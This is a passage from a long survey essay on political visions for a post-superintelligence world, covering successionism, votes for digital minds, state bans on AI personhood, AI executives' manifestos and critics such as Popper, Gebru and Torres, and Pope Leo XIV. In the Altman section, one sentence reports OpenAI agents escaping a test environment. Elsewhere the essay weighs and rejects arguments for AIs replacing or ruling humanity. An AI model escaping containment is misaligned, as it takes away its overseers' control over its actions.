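The successionists' strongest argument is that a being's moral importance depends on its mind, not its ancestry. If surgeons replaced a woman's brain cells one at a time with electronic parts that did the same work, and her thoughts and feelings never changed, it would be arbitrary to say that she had lost her moral importance. Bostrom argued in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* for a concept of dignity wide enough to include posthumans, though he was defending human enhancement, not the replacement of humans.

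The argument becomes more threatening when successionists add that some minds matter more than others. *Superhuman Moral Standing* considers the common view that human lives matter more than other animals' lives because humans have richer pleasures and pains. On that view, a machine capable of far more happiness than any person might matter more. Anyone who ranks humans above dogs for this reason needs to explain why such a machine should not rank above humans.

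One answer to the argument that more valuable successors should replace humans is that people alive now have claims that others' greater value does not cancel. A hospital may not kill a patient to make room for a happier one, and a genius has no stronger right to life than anyone else. On this view, the value of a possible successor is a reason to create it, but does not justify removing the people already here. This rules out violent replacement, but is a weaker objection to replacement through a gradual decline in births.

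The essay *Why I am not a successionist* defends a preference for our own descendants even if other successors would produce more total value. It gives the example of chimpanzees who raise llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The essay treats this as quite different from chimpanzees evolving into humans, even if the llamas are admirable. Most people accept this kind of partiality towards their own families. It can justify wanting humanity to continue, but not mistreating conscious machines.

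Another answer is that nobody yet knows whether a successor would experience anything. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness depends on being a living organism and that AI is unlikely to have it on current trajectories, though it becomes more plausible as systems become more like brains or living things. Computational functionalists think that the right computation is enough, whatever carries it out. If Seth is right, the woman with the electronic brain might slowly lose consciousness while still insisting that she felt fine. Conversation cannot settle the matter, because language models learn from billions of human descriptions of feelings and could produce similar ones without feeling anything.

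Doubt about whether a successor civilisation would be conscious isn't enough to persuade someone who only wants to maximise value. If a conscious successor civilisation would be worth a million times as much as a human one, even a 1 per cent chance that it was conscious would give it an expected value 10,000 times as high. The case for caution depends on how much value a delay would lose. If the future could last a billion years, a century's delay would use up one ten-millionth of it. Research that lowered the chance of handing the universe to unfeeling machines by one percentage point would be worth 100,000 times what the delay lost. Sutton would reply that nobody can make everyone wait, so the case for caution also depends on whether governments can cooperate.

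Some people want AIs to lead humanity without replacing it. Forethought has published an argument for handing decisions to AIs that reflect on moral questions, partly on the grounds that such AIs are likely to be more virtuous than people. Even if they are, ruling well would not give them a right to replace humanity.

### Sharing the world

Supporters of digital citizenship want new minds to join society, and many, like Hughes, base their case on personhood. In December 2015 Zoltan Istvan, then running for US president as a transhumanist, delivered a Transhumanist Bill of Rights to the Capitol in Washington. Under the bill, humans, sentient AIs, cyborgs and other advanced beings would have a right to end involuntary suffering, improve themselves and live indefinitely. Members of the US Transhumanist Party later rewrote it. The 2018 version covers digital intelligences and grants reproductive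 freedom, including the freedom to create "mind clones".

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Bostrom and Carl Shulman examined what such a society would owe its members. They expected some digital minds to be "super-beneficiaries", which would get much more well-being than humans from the same resources. Such minds might need fewer resources to live, think thousands of times faster, feel stronger pleasures and reproduce in minutes. Simply maximising well-being would mean giving them all the resources.

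Bostrom and Shulman's compromise relies on a point Bostrom also made with Dafoe and Flynn, that some values take few resources to satisfy. Digital minds could receive 99.99 per cent of resources, and in a much richer economy humans could still live in luxury on the rest. The arrangement divides wealth well but does not settle who governs, and humans would need some political power to keep even their small share.

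### One citizen, 200,001 copies

If each copy of a digital citizen could vote, one citizen could overturn an election by copying itself. In a city of 1,000,000 voters that had rejected a proposal by 600,000 votes to 400,000, a digital citizen on the losing side could make 200,001 copies of itself and win a second vote without any original voter changing their mind. At $10 a month per copy, this would cost about $2 million a month, so whoever owned enough computers could buy elections.

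The city could count one vote per original and make all the copies share it, which would restore the first result. This seems fair on the day of copying, when the copies agree about nearly everything, but they diverge as they have different experiences. Sutton told Patel that an AI might send a copy away to learn something and find it too changed, or too dangerous, to reabsorb. After twenty years, the city might contain 200,002 individuals with their own jobs and opinions, each holding a tiny fraction of a vote. Identical twins also begin with the same genes, but each has a full vote.

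Alternatively, the city could limit copying and give each permitted copy a full vote. If each digital citizen could make one copy every eighteen years, a single lineage would need 324 years to overturn the result, but a thousand like-minded citizens would need only 144. This rule would keep votes equal but restrict digital citizens' reproduction, while humans could still have as many children as they liked. Officials would also have to inspect private computers for unregistered minds. A cheaper rule would make whoever creates a copy pay for its upkeep in advance. Eighty years at $10 a month would raise the cost of overturning the result to about $1.9 billion, but only the rich could then afford to make copies, and the cost would fall as computing became cheaper.

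Weighted voting is the least equal option. If each copy's vote counted as a tenth of a human vote, about two million copies could still change the result. A fixed share for all digital citizens together works better. If that share were 10 per cent and humans split 60 to 40, the losing side would reach only 46 per cent even if every digital citizen joined it. But if digital citizens became 99 per cent of the population, one human vote would count for as much as 891 of theirs. If they were conscious, this would be the kind of minority rule that democracies have spent two centuries abolishing.

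If digital citizens can copy themselves without limit and every copy gets an equal vote, copying can decide elections. Limiting the rate of copying seems the least bad choice, because democracies already let groups with higher birth rates gain influence over generations. Gradual growth gives new citizens time to form their own views and everyone else time to persuade them. A city could also let copies share a vote at first and earn separate votes as they diverge, but it would need a way to measure divergence without reading their minds.

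### What lawmakers and companies have done

Legal personhood carries far fewer rights than citizenship. Companies have it, so they can own property and sign contracts, but they cannot vote. The American states of Idaho and Utah denied AI even legal personhood, in 2022 and 2024 respectively. In September 2025 the Ohio legislator Thaddeus Claggett introduced a bill that would declare AI systems nonsentient, bar them from marrying, owning property or running companies, and hold the people behind them responsible for harm. Cody Maynard proposed a ban on AI personhood in Oklahoma for the 2026 session.

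These lawmakers have a practical reason to worry, because a company could try to shift blame onto a machine that has no money to pay victims. Making owners liable addresses this directly. A legislature can decide how courts should treat AI systems, but it cannot settle by vote whether they have feelings, so permanently declaring that they do not could be a serious mistake.

American courts have been just as unwilling to treat AI systems as people. In March 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that copyright law requires a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision a year later.

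Anthropic has done more in public about the possible welfare of its models than any other AI company. It began a research programme on the subject in April 2025, and that August it enabled some Claude models to end persistently abusive conversations. In November it promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, and to interview models about their preferences before retiring them. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic describes the model's moral status as deeply uncertain.

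Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's consumer AI business, took the opposite view in August 2025. He argued that companies should not build AI that seems conscious, because people would campaign for its rights and citizenship without good evidence that it feels anything. Both positions leave the decision with the companies. A business that sells AI labour has a financial reason to deny that its products are persons, while one that sells AI companionship has a reason to make them seem like persons. Anthropic's measures cost it little, and none gives a model a right it could enforce against the company.

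## The futures described by the heads of AI companies

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX have all publicly described how people will live once machines can outthink them. Between them, they have proposed what to tax, which countries should lead and how people will spend their days without jobs. These proposals are political programmes, though the five men seldom call them political, and these men have more power than most ideologists to carry their programmes out.

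### Promises and dates

Amodei made the most detailed promises in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He defined "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for weeks and to run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026, and described the five to ten years after that.

Amodei did not expect intelligence to solve everything at once, because growing cells and running drug trials take time. But he thought that major discoveries, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, come about once a year and drive more than half of progress in biology. A few gifted people make most of these discoveries, often long after they became possible. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could be used to edit genes. Amodei therefore guessed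 that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, and achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years. He expected this to prevent or treat nearly all infectious disease, cut cancer deaths by 95 per cent or more, cure most mental illness and double the human lifespan to 150.

The lifespan figure has the weakest support. Amodei argued that life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75, so a compressed century could double it again. Most of that gain came from saving children, as he acknowledged. An American aged 65 could expect about 12 more years of life in 1900 and about 18 in 2000, so another century like the last would give an old person about six extra years. Living to 150 would require medicine to slow ageing, and his evidence that it could was drugs that lengthen the lives of rats by 25 to 50 per cent.

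He was less sure about poverty. His "dream scenario" was growth of 20 per cent a year in developing countries, which he said would bring sub-Saharan Africa, where GDP is about $2,000 a person, up to China's present level in five to ten years. China's figure is about $13,000, so at that rate the region would need slightly more than ten years if its population stood still, and about twelve if its population kept growing at 2.5 per cent a year. No large region has grown so fast, and the East Asian economies he took as his model grew at about half that rate.

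Altman prefers to make the change sound ordinary. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), he forecast AI systems with novel insights in 2026, robots doing real-world tasks in 2027, and "wildly abundant" intelligence and energy in the 2030s. The first forecast has held up, since AI systems have now proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove. He expected the cost of intelligence to fall towards the cost of electricity, and put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours. At 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, a dollar of electricity would power about 20,000 such queries, though an agent that works for days uses far more energy than a query.

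By July 2026 Altman was saying "We are now, like, in the singularity", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. Musk said the same. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed because the OpenAI agents that had just escaped a test environment were still pursuing a task that people had set, and OpenAI could shut them down. Altman describes a gradual singularity in which each wonder soon becomes routine. Almost any new capability then counts as a sign that the singularity has begun, so it is hard to say what would show him wrong. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz made the more serious complaint that Altman was trying to persuade readers that everything would be fine, when by default it would not be.

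Hassabis published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July 2026, and Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) described it as a personal manifesto. He wrote that AGI is probably a few years away and that its impact might be "10x of the Industrial Revolution at 10x the speed", until resources no longer limit human progress. The first "10x" is ambiguous. British output per person roughly doubled between 1760 and 1870, so ten times that gain would make people eleven times richer, while ten such doublings would make them about a thousand times richer. At ten times the speed, either change would take about eleven years. In an interview that Lichtenberg (2026) reported, Hassabis said he expects a turbulent transition of about a decade before the age of "radical abundance".

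Since 2023, Elon Musk has said that AI and robots will bring a "universal high income" rather than a universal basic income. In November 2025 he told an investment forum in Washington that work would be optional within ten to twenty years. He compared choosing to work with growing vegetables that one could buy in a shop.

### Where the money would come from

In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) argued that software able to think would shift power from labour to capital and leave most people worse off unless governments changed their policies. The title refers to the steady fall in the cost of computing, and Altman imagined the prices of housing, food and education also halving every two years for decades. He told an audience at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), in *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI*, that the cost of intelligence would halve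 every two years or faster.

Sam Altman proposed an American Equity Fund that would pay an equal share to every adult citizen. Each year, large companies would pay the fund 2.5 per cent of their market value in shares, and landowners would pay 2.5 per cent of the value of their land in cash. Altman valued American companies at about $50 trillion and private land at $30 trillion. He assumed that both values would double in a decade, though the tax would lower them somewhat, and estimated that each of 250 million adults would by then receive about $13,500 a year.

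The cleverest part of the plan is that companies could pay the tax in shares. A company with no profits could still pay, and the public would gradually become an owner. If companies issued new shares for the tax and citizens kept them all, the original shareholders would hold only half of each company after 27 years. The plan comes close to universal basic capital, which gives every person an ownership stake in productive assets, and it would do more for equality than its modest dividend alone. The effect would be weaker if citizens sold their shares, as most Russians sold their privatisation vouchers.

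The essay's assumptions about prices do not fit well together. If prices halved every two years, $13,500 would buy in ten years what $432,000 buys now. But Altman also assumed that the price of land, which housing requires, would double. The fund would pay only Americans, although AI would lower wages in other countries too.

Altman has become much less definite since his 2021 plan. In *The Gentle Singularity* he wrote that a richer world could consider new policies and that a new social contract would probably emerge gradually. According to Fortune (2026), he said in March 2026 that AI upsets the balance between labour and capital on which capitalism has relied, and added, "I don't think anyone knows what to do". OpenAI has since published proposals on industrial policy, but the 2021 plan is still the clearest under his own name.

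Amodei moved in the opposite direction, from vague predictions to specific warnings. In 2024 he thought people would keep useful work for a while because AI would leave some tasks for them. After that, he thought, the economy would need a design nobody had yet imagined, with a basic income as only a small part of it. He suggested in passing that an economy of AI systems might distribute resources to humans according to what the systems thought worth rewarding, which would give machines control over everyone's income. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he repeated a warning from 2025 that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He also imagined AI, chip and related companies worth about $30 trillion together, and personal fortunes in the trillions.

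Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought the essay's remedies mattered more than its warnings. Amodei wants progressive taxes, possibly aimed at AI companies, and tells billionaires that if they oppose a good tax they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". He suggests that very rich companies might keep paying employees who no longer produce value. He and his co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. The gifts may do a great deal of good, but the givers choose the causes. Paying idle employees would help only people who happened to work for such companies at the time.

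By Altman's own figures, a 2.5 per cent levy on companies worth $30 trillion would raise $750 billion a year, or $3,000 for each American adult. That is too little to live on, so a government would have to tax much more of the economy than the AI industry.

Musk has given little detail on how anyone would set or guarantee the universal high income he predicts. Hassabis deliberately leaves open which economic models would let everyone thrive after scarcity, and says that technologists alone should not answer that question.

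They all worry less about how people would fill their time. Amodei swims and plays video games without minding that someone else does both better, and he thinks meaning comes mostly from other people. Altman expects jobs to survive in some form because humans care what other humans do. He hopes the jobs of the distant future will look fake to us but feel important to the people doing them, just as our jobs might look fake to a medieval farmer. This comparison leaves out workers' bargaining power, since employers pay for today's "fake" jobs because they need someone to do them, while a job that exists only to satisfy the worker would need someone willing to fund it.

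### Power concentrated or power spread

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure the supply of advanced chips, deny them to rivals and gain military superiority. It would offer the benefits of AI to any country that supported its strategy of promoting democracy, until its opponents found it better to accept this offer than to compete. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union fell and liberal democracy seemed to have won.

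The offer conflicts with his hopes for the poor. He wants half of AI's health benefits to reach the poorest countries within five to ten years and calls this a moral imperative, but several of the poorest countries are dictatorships. If the coalition withheld medicines from those countries, sick people would suffer for their rulers' choices, and if it gave medicines to everyone, it would lose part of its leverage.

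If China expects a rival to gain permanent superiority, it has strong reason to race, steal or sabotage. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would attack the data centres of any country that came close to dominance. Amodei instead fears that an autocracy could gain a permanent lead, because each generation of AI helps to build the next. He relies on China being several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity. That gives democracies some time, but a temporary lead is a weak basis for expecting permanent superiority.

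In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranks the actors most likely to misuse AI to seize power: the Chinese Communist Party, then democracies with strong AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centres, then AI companies. He would forbid democracies to use AI for mass surveillance or propaganda against their own citizens, and he worries that a handful of people might command an army of drones. He notes that safeguards are already eroding in some democracies, but he does not propose a way for an entente of democracies to deal with a member that stopped being democratic.

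Altman wants to first solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people want over the long term, and then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". He offers no plan for what to do if companies build superintelligence before they can align it. He also says that the industry is "building a brain for the world". If a billion people rent the same brain from a few firms, they have access to it but do not control it, because the firms can change the price or the rules, or refuse to serve someone.

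In a manifesto of July 2026, Mark Zuckerberg focused on empowering individuals, called invention the main purpose of superintelligence, and argued that safety comes from spreading and balancing power. He had already set out part of this view in a letter of July 2025, *Personal Superintelligence*. In it he criticised unnamed rivals who would automate all valuable work centrally and leave humanity living on "a dole of its output". He wanted each person to have an assistant that knew them well and helped them pursue their own goals, and he thought the rest of the decade would decide which future people got. In his vision, ordinary people are inventors or creators, but many people don't want to invent anything and most inventions earn nothing, so many would still need another income. The balance of power is also incomplete, because Meta would supply the assistants and Zuckerberg controls a majority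 of the votes at Meta.

Amodei opposes such a balance mainly because of biological weapons. Like Bostrom, he fears the few people who want mass destruction, and he thinks an engineered virus would do much of its damage before defenders could organise vaccines and treatment. Balance works better against a would-be dictator, who must overcome many opponents with similar tools. So Amodei and the advocate of balance each have a good answer to the danger they fear most. A company could combine the two answers by giving everyone a capable assistant that refuses to help with weapons, but someone would have to decide what it refuses.

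Hassabis proposes that the United States act first by setting up a standards body able to coordinate a slowdown, and he hopes that other countries would join. The body would have independent experts on its board, but industry would provide most of its money. At Stanford in June 2026, he worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading companies, according to Stanford GSB (2026).

Musk's vision includes no such mechanisms, and he has been open about wanting control. In October 2025 he told Tesla's investors that he would be uncomfortable building a "robot army" without strong influence over it. He expects the same robots to produce a high income for everyone. In November, shareholders approved a pay plan that could raise his stake to about a quarter of the company.

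None of these men says he wants machines to rule. In November 2026 Wang, whom Zuckerberg hired in 2025 to lead Meta's AI work, publicly opposed a "handover" of society to AI. This aligned Meta with Amodei's public statements in the dispute over handoverism. But the five visions differ as much as the older ideologies do over which humans would be in charge.

### How such texts claim authority

Emilio Barkett, a researcher at Columbia University, thinks these essays help give their writers the power they already appear to have. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares *Machines of Loving Grace* with Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, a much shorter essay from September 2024. It uses the idea of a "sociotechnical imaginary" from science studies, which means a shared vision of a desirable future that institutions promote in public. Barkett examined what each essay includes and omits,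 and found four rhetorical moves in each.

Altman and Amodei both reject the role of prophet but still make prophecies. Amodei objects to leaders who talk as if they were guiding their people to salvation, yet he forecasts the end of most disease. Both present AGI as the next stage of history, and Altman traces a sequence from the Stone Age through the Industrial Age to the Intelligence Age. They admit risks but don't let them change their conclusions. They also make their companies seem necessary without presenting them as businesses with investors and competitors. Barkett argues that because the two companies are rivals with different cultures, the similarities must come partly from the position such companies are in. He worries that people lose sight of other futures, with slower development or different leaders, because nobody bothers to argue against them.

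Both essays use the rhetorical moves Barkett describes, but two essays cannot show that these moves are distinctive of AI companies. The *Communist Manifesto* also claimed that history was on its side, and many politicians concede a difficulty and then ignore it. Barkett acknowledges that he has no comparable case of a company that wrote differently, and no evidence on whether readers were persuaded. He also understates how much Amodei hedges. Barkett argues that Amodei makes the triumph of liberal democracy look inevitable, but Amodei called it "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". Barkett also counts two mentions of Anthropic in the essay when there are four, though that is still few.

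Essays that Barkett did not study provide a rough test of his argument. In 2026 Amodei put AI companies on his list of threats and asked for close scrutiny of them, and Hassabis described a commercial race that is outrunning scientific understanding. Both passages conflict with the fourth move. But the claim of inevitability grew stronger. In *The Adolescence of Technology* Amodei wrote that powerful AI was probably inevitable from the moment people invented the transistor, and that stopping or even substantially slowing it was "fundamentally untenable". He supported this by applying Vinge's point about competition to autocracies, which he thought would continue if democracies stopped. Because he stated this argument, people can dispute it on the evidence.

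Amodei defends writing such essays on the grounds that fear is not enough to bring people together, and that a concrete vision does more for debate than a cautious, abstract one. He had held back earlier partly because he thought it bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book". A stronger reason than inspiration is that people who are building something that may change everyone's life owe the public an account of what they are trying to do. If Anthropic and OpenAI kept silent, they would be no less powerful, and voters and legislators would have to guess at their aims.

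Readers can already use the published record to compare the tax rates Altman proposed in 2021 with his admission in 2026 that nobody knows what to do, or what Amodei said about slowing AI in January 2026 with his call for a slowdown that September. Amodei can say that he had promised to support stronger measures if the evidence of danger grew. But he and Altman choose when to explain themselves and what to leave out, and a reader who finds a contradiction cannot make them respond.

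## The case against designing a post-singularity society

Altman, Amodei and their rivals agree with Hughes, Bastani and MacAskill that somebody should describe the society that ought to follow superintelligence. Many critics disagree. Some argue that designs for a whole society lead to coercion. Others trace these particular designs to eugenics, argue that they threaten human nature, or think the subject helps powerful people gain more power.

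### Popper and the trouble with blueprints

The philosopher Karl Popper made the classic argument against blueprints for a whole society in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He contrasted utopian engineering, which starts from such a blueprint, with piecemeal engineering, which tackles the worst existing evils one at a time.

Popper thought utopian planners would turn to force even if they meant well. People disagree about the ideal society, and no experiment can show who is right. The plan also takes longer than a lifetime, so the planners have to stop later generations from changing the goal. Every large reform hurts somebody, so planners learn to ignore complaints, including those that point to real mistakes. Changing everything together also makes the cause of a problem harder to find than changing one thing at a time. If a government changes ten things at once and life gets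 worse, any of 1,023 combinations of those changes could be to blame.

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper also argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends partly on discoveries that nobody can know in advance. This is a problem for people who define the singularity as the point after which earlier experience is no guide. The political scientist Henry Farrell similarly argues in Programmable Mutter's *Our Future Is Being Devoured By Feral Thought Experiments* that believers in the singularity treat an imagined future as settled and interpret the present only as a path towards it.

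Popper did accept conditional predictions, for example that tariffs on food will raise the cost of living. A prediction of the same kind is that once machines do all the work, people who own nothing will go hungry unless someone gives them an income. Governments can prepare for that hunger without knowing whether or when it will happen, as they prepare for floods.

The moral side of the case doesn't depend on prediction. Sasha Mudd writes in Prospect's *The sirens of the AI apocalypse* that the catastrophes of the twentieth century taught people to distrust visions "magnificent enough to make present people look expendable". Mudd draws on Hannah Arendt's account of how totalitarian movements made human beings superfluous. On this view, governments may take bold risks, but a splendid goal cannot by itself excuse sacrificing particular people. Andreessen would answer that delay sacrifices people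 too, because patients die waiting for cures. But dying before anyone has found a cure is a misfortune, whereas a government wrongs people if it knowingly exposes them to a disaster for the sake of future generations. Mudd's principle therefore limits what people may do to each other in pursuit of progress, but it doesn't settle how fast research should go.

Piecemeal reform has limits too, because it works only if mistakes are small enough to survive and people notice them in time. If a reform's faults take five years to appear and new technology forces another reform every year, four later reforms will depend on the first by the time its faults appear. A company that releases self-improving AI may also change all of society at once without any plan, so refusing to draw up plans does not guarantee that change stays piecemeal.

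Stephen Cave (2026), in *Principles for a New Utopianism*, an essay for the institute that Google DeepMind runs, proposes a middle course. Cave, who directs a research centre on AI at Cambridge, argues that averting apocalypse is not enough and that people must decide which changes they want from AGI. Drawing on the turmoil of the twentieth century, he recommends a utopianism with three qualities:

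- **Pragmatism.** Utopians should aim for the conditions in which people can flourish, and use AGI to help establish them. A goal of this kind leaves people room to flourish in different ways.
- **Humility.** Popper's objection was mostly to planners who could not admit a mistake. A humble utopian would expect to be wrong about some things and would revise the goal.
- **Hope.** Fear of disaster tells people what to avoid. They also need some idea of what they want in order to choose between the safe options.

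Popper allowed for this when he wrote that a piecemeal reformer may or may not have a blueprint in mind. But humility is a poor safeguard if it depends on the character of whoever is in charge. It has to be backed by elections, courts and expiry dates that work even when leaders are sure of themselves. More's extropia and Wood's preference for reversible steps come close to meeting this standard, but Bostrom's singleton does not, because it could block any correction.

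### One bundle with eugenic roots?

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, and Émile Torres object to the designs' origins. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Modern cosmists want minds to spread through the universe, rationalists belong to an online community that formed around Yudkowsky, and longtermists think improving the distant future is a moral priority. In their 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, Gebru and Torres argue that the drive to build AGI has its roots in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics.

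Gebru and Torres base part of their case on transhumanism's historical links to eugenics. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word transhumanism, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. The University of Fribourg centre for faith and society notes that he was still warning in 1962 that civilisation was becoming "dysgenic", meaning that people's inherited qualities were getting worse. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises Gebru and Torres's paper, which also distinguishes two waves of eugenics. In the first, reformers and governments tried to control who had children. The second began when genetic engineering made it conceivable to change children directly, and its supporters usually leave the choice to parents.

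Other evidence concerns people and money. Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures" among possible existential risks in 2002, though he thought genetic engineering would probably arrive before they mattered. In 2023 he apologised for a 1996 email in which he called Black people less intelligent than white people. Goertzel helped popularise the term AGI. Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on existential risk, were early investors in DeepMind. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, then a leading donor to effective altruism, led a $580 million investment in Anthropic in 2022. In Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, Torres describes giving talks at longtermist organisations and publishing dozens of articles defending longtermism before rejecting it.

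Gebru and Torres conclude that old prejudices survive in the movement to build AGI, and that its members use the language of safety to avoid accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which people can test, instead of a machine meant to do everything. Their argument about testing is strong and does not depend on their account of the movement's history. A 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Gebru found that commercial programs that identify a person's gender from a photograph were wrong for up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. The researchers could measure this because the task was narrow. The study also shows that software can discriminate without an AGI ideology behind it.

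James Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh gave the main reply from the left in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They argue that the acronym is used to condemn very different philosophies by association and to treat them as the project of a Silicon Valley clique, ignoring the socialists who also wanted to remake humanity. They want a left-wing futurism to compete with the billionaires' version, and they returned to this theme in Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025). Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, goes through the seven strands and doubts that the label explains much about the people it covers.

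Hughes and Sennesh are right that transhumanism has a left-wing tradition. Haldane and Bernal were socialists, and left-wing members of the World Transhumanist Association outnumbered its conservatives and libertarians. But Haldane also wanted to control births, which supports half of Gebru and Torres's argument. Transhumanism does have eugenic ancestry, on the left as well as the right.

Where ideas came from is still weak evidence of what people believe now. Ronald Fisher and Karl Pearson, who developed much of modern statistics, were eugenicists. Sweden sterilised about 60,000 people between the 1930s and the 1970s, mostly under social democratic governments. Neither fact shows that today's statisticians or social democrats are eugenicists. The acronym is also a poor guide to what people want done about AI. Yudkowsky wants an international ban on superintelligence, while Andreessen counts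 the idea of existential risk among his enemies. Globaia, which produced an explanatory guide to the paper, says many people who work on AI do not know how close they are to these ideologies.

A better test is whether an ideology makes people's worth depend on their abilities, as the eugenicists did. More's belief that economic success is a sign of moral superiority fails this test, and so does any successionist argument that more capable minds may push humans aside. Most effective altruists pass easily, since they usually argue that a life in a poor country should count as much as one in a rich country.

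### Limits worth keeping

Conservative and religious critics think that transhumanists cannot pass this test because they misunderstand why people are equal. When *Foreign Policy* asked several writers in 2004 to name the world's most dangerous idea, the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama chose transhumanism. He had argued in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that equal rights depend on "Factor X", something all humans share beneath their differences in talent, looks and class. He thought it was the way reason, language, emotion and other abilities combine in a human being, rather than any one of them. People who redesigned themselves might lose Factor X, and their descendants could claim rights that ordinary people lacked.

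Fukuyama also thought that people's virtues and faults are connected. He believed that people who could not feel jealousy would not feel love, and that a species incapable of violence could not defend itself. Engineers who removed a fault might therefore damage something they valued.

Factor X is hard to use because Fukuyama could not say how much change would destroy it. People already differ in their genes and abilities, and nobody thinks that a cochlear implant or a vaccine makes someone no longer human. Bostrom's answer, that posthumans can have dignity too, shows that rights need not depend on a shared biology, but not that posthumans would respect ours. David Hume wrote in 1751 that if we lived among rational creatures too weak to resist us or make us feel their resentment, the laws of humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us. If Hume was right,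 Fukuyama's fear is reasonable even if Factor X does not exist, because posthumans with enough power over us would not be bound by justice in how they treated us.

The Catholic Church explains equality differently. In *Antiqua et Nova* (January 2025), two Vatican departments described AI as a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it. Pope Leo XIV went much further in May 2026 with *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical (a letter that sets out papal teaching), which he presented alongside Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic.

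According to Where Peter Is' *Leo's First Encyclical*, Pope Leo argues that a person's dignity "does not depend on the capacities he possesses" because it is a gift from God. He warns people against seeing themselves as projects to optimise, and says that a mistake, which an algorithm must correct, can begin a profound change in a person. Catholic Culture's *Pope Leo breaks new ground with encyclical on AI* (2026) also quotes him on accepting human limits and weakness instead of treating them as errors. Leo does not oppose AI as such. He compares the choice it presents to one between building the Tower of Babel, a single proud project, and rebuilding the walls of Jerusalem, which a whole people did together piece by piece. His preference for the second resembles Popper's preference for piecemeal reform over utopian planning.

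The encyclical also has its own political programme. Leo complains that private companies with more resources than many governments now drive technological development, and asks for independent audits and fair access to data. He draws on earlier Catholic teaching, including the universal destination of goods, which holds that the world's goods are meant for everyone and so limits the rights of private owners. Another principle he uses is subsidiarity, which holds that higher authorities should not take over what smaller communities can do for themselves. According to OSV News' *'Magnifica Humanitas'*, Leo adds that a "more moral AI" is not enough if a few people decide what counts as moral. That objection applies to both Yudkowsky's extrapolated wishes and Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

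People who don't believe in God need another reason to accept equal dignity, and believers disagree about what follows from it. Lincoln Cannon, the Mormon who defended transhumanism against Carrico, sees no conflict between his religion and enhancement. Limits are also hard to identify. The Church has run hospitals for centuries, and doctors now treat many conditions that people once accepted as part of life. Someone who approves of treating cancer in an 80-year-old needs a further argument against slowing the ageing that made the cancer more likely.

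The disagreement about machines is sharper. Leo holds that AI systems have no experiences, feel no joy or pain, and do not understand what they produce, according to Engadget's *Pope Leo calls for AI to serve humanity and not concentrate power*. If he is wrong about some future system, reserving this dignity for human beings could leave a suffering machine unprotected. Hughes's test of mental capacity could instead exclude people with advanced dementia. A society could avoid both mistakes by giving full rights to every human being, whatever their abilities, and protecting any other being that can suffer. It would still have to decide what to do when the two groups' interests conflict.

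### Prophecy as a bid for power

Leo worries that a few companies will control AI. James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks that talk of superintelligence helps them get that control. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025), he calls the prophecy "a strategy for power". Company heads who warn of extinction present themselves as the only people responsible enough to prevent it, and their predictions that AGI is certain turn the question of whether to build it into the question of who should build it first. He also points out that forecasters have promised human-level AI in a couple of decades since the middle of the last century, a date close enough to attract money but too far away for anyone to hold them to it.

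O'Sullivan says this has already influenced the law. President Biden's 2023 executive order mentioned civil rights and workers but placed its strictest requirements on developers of very large models, and Britain created a taskforce mainly to address extreme risks. Meanwhile, warehouse workers were still controlled by algorithms that track their movements.

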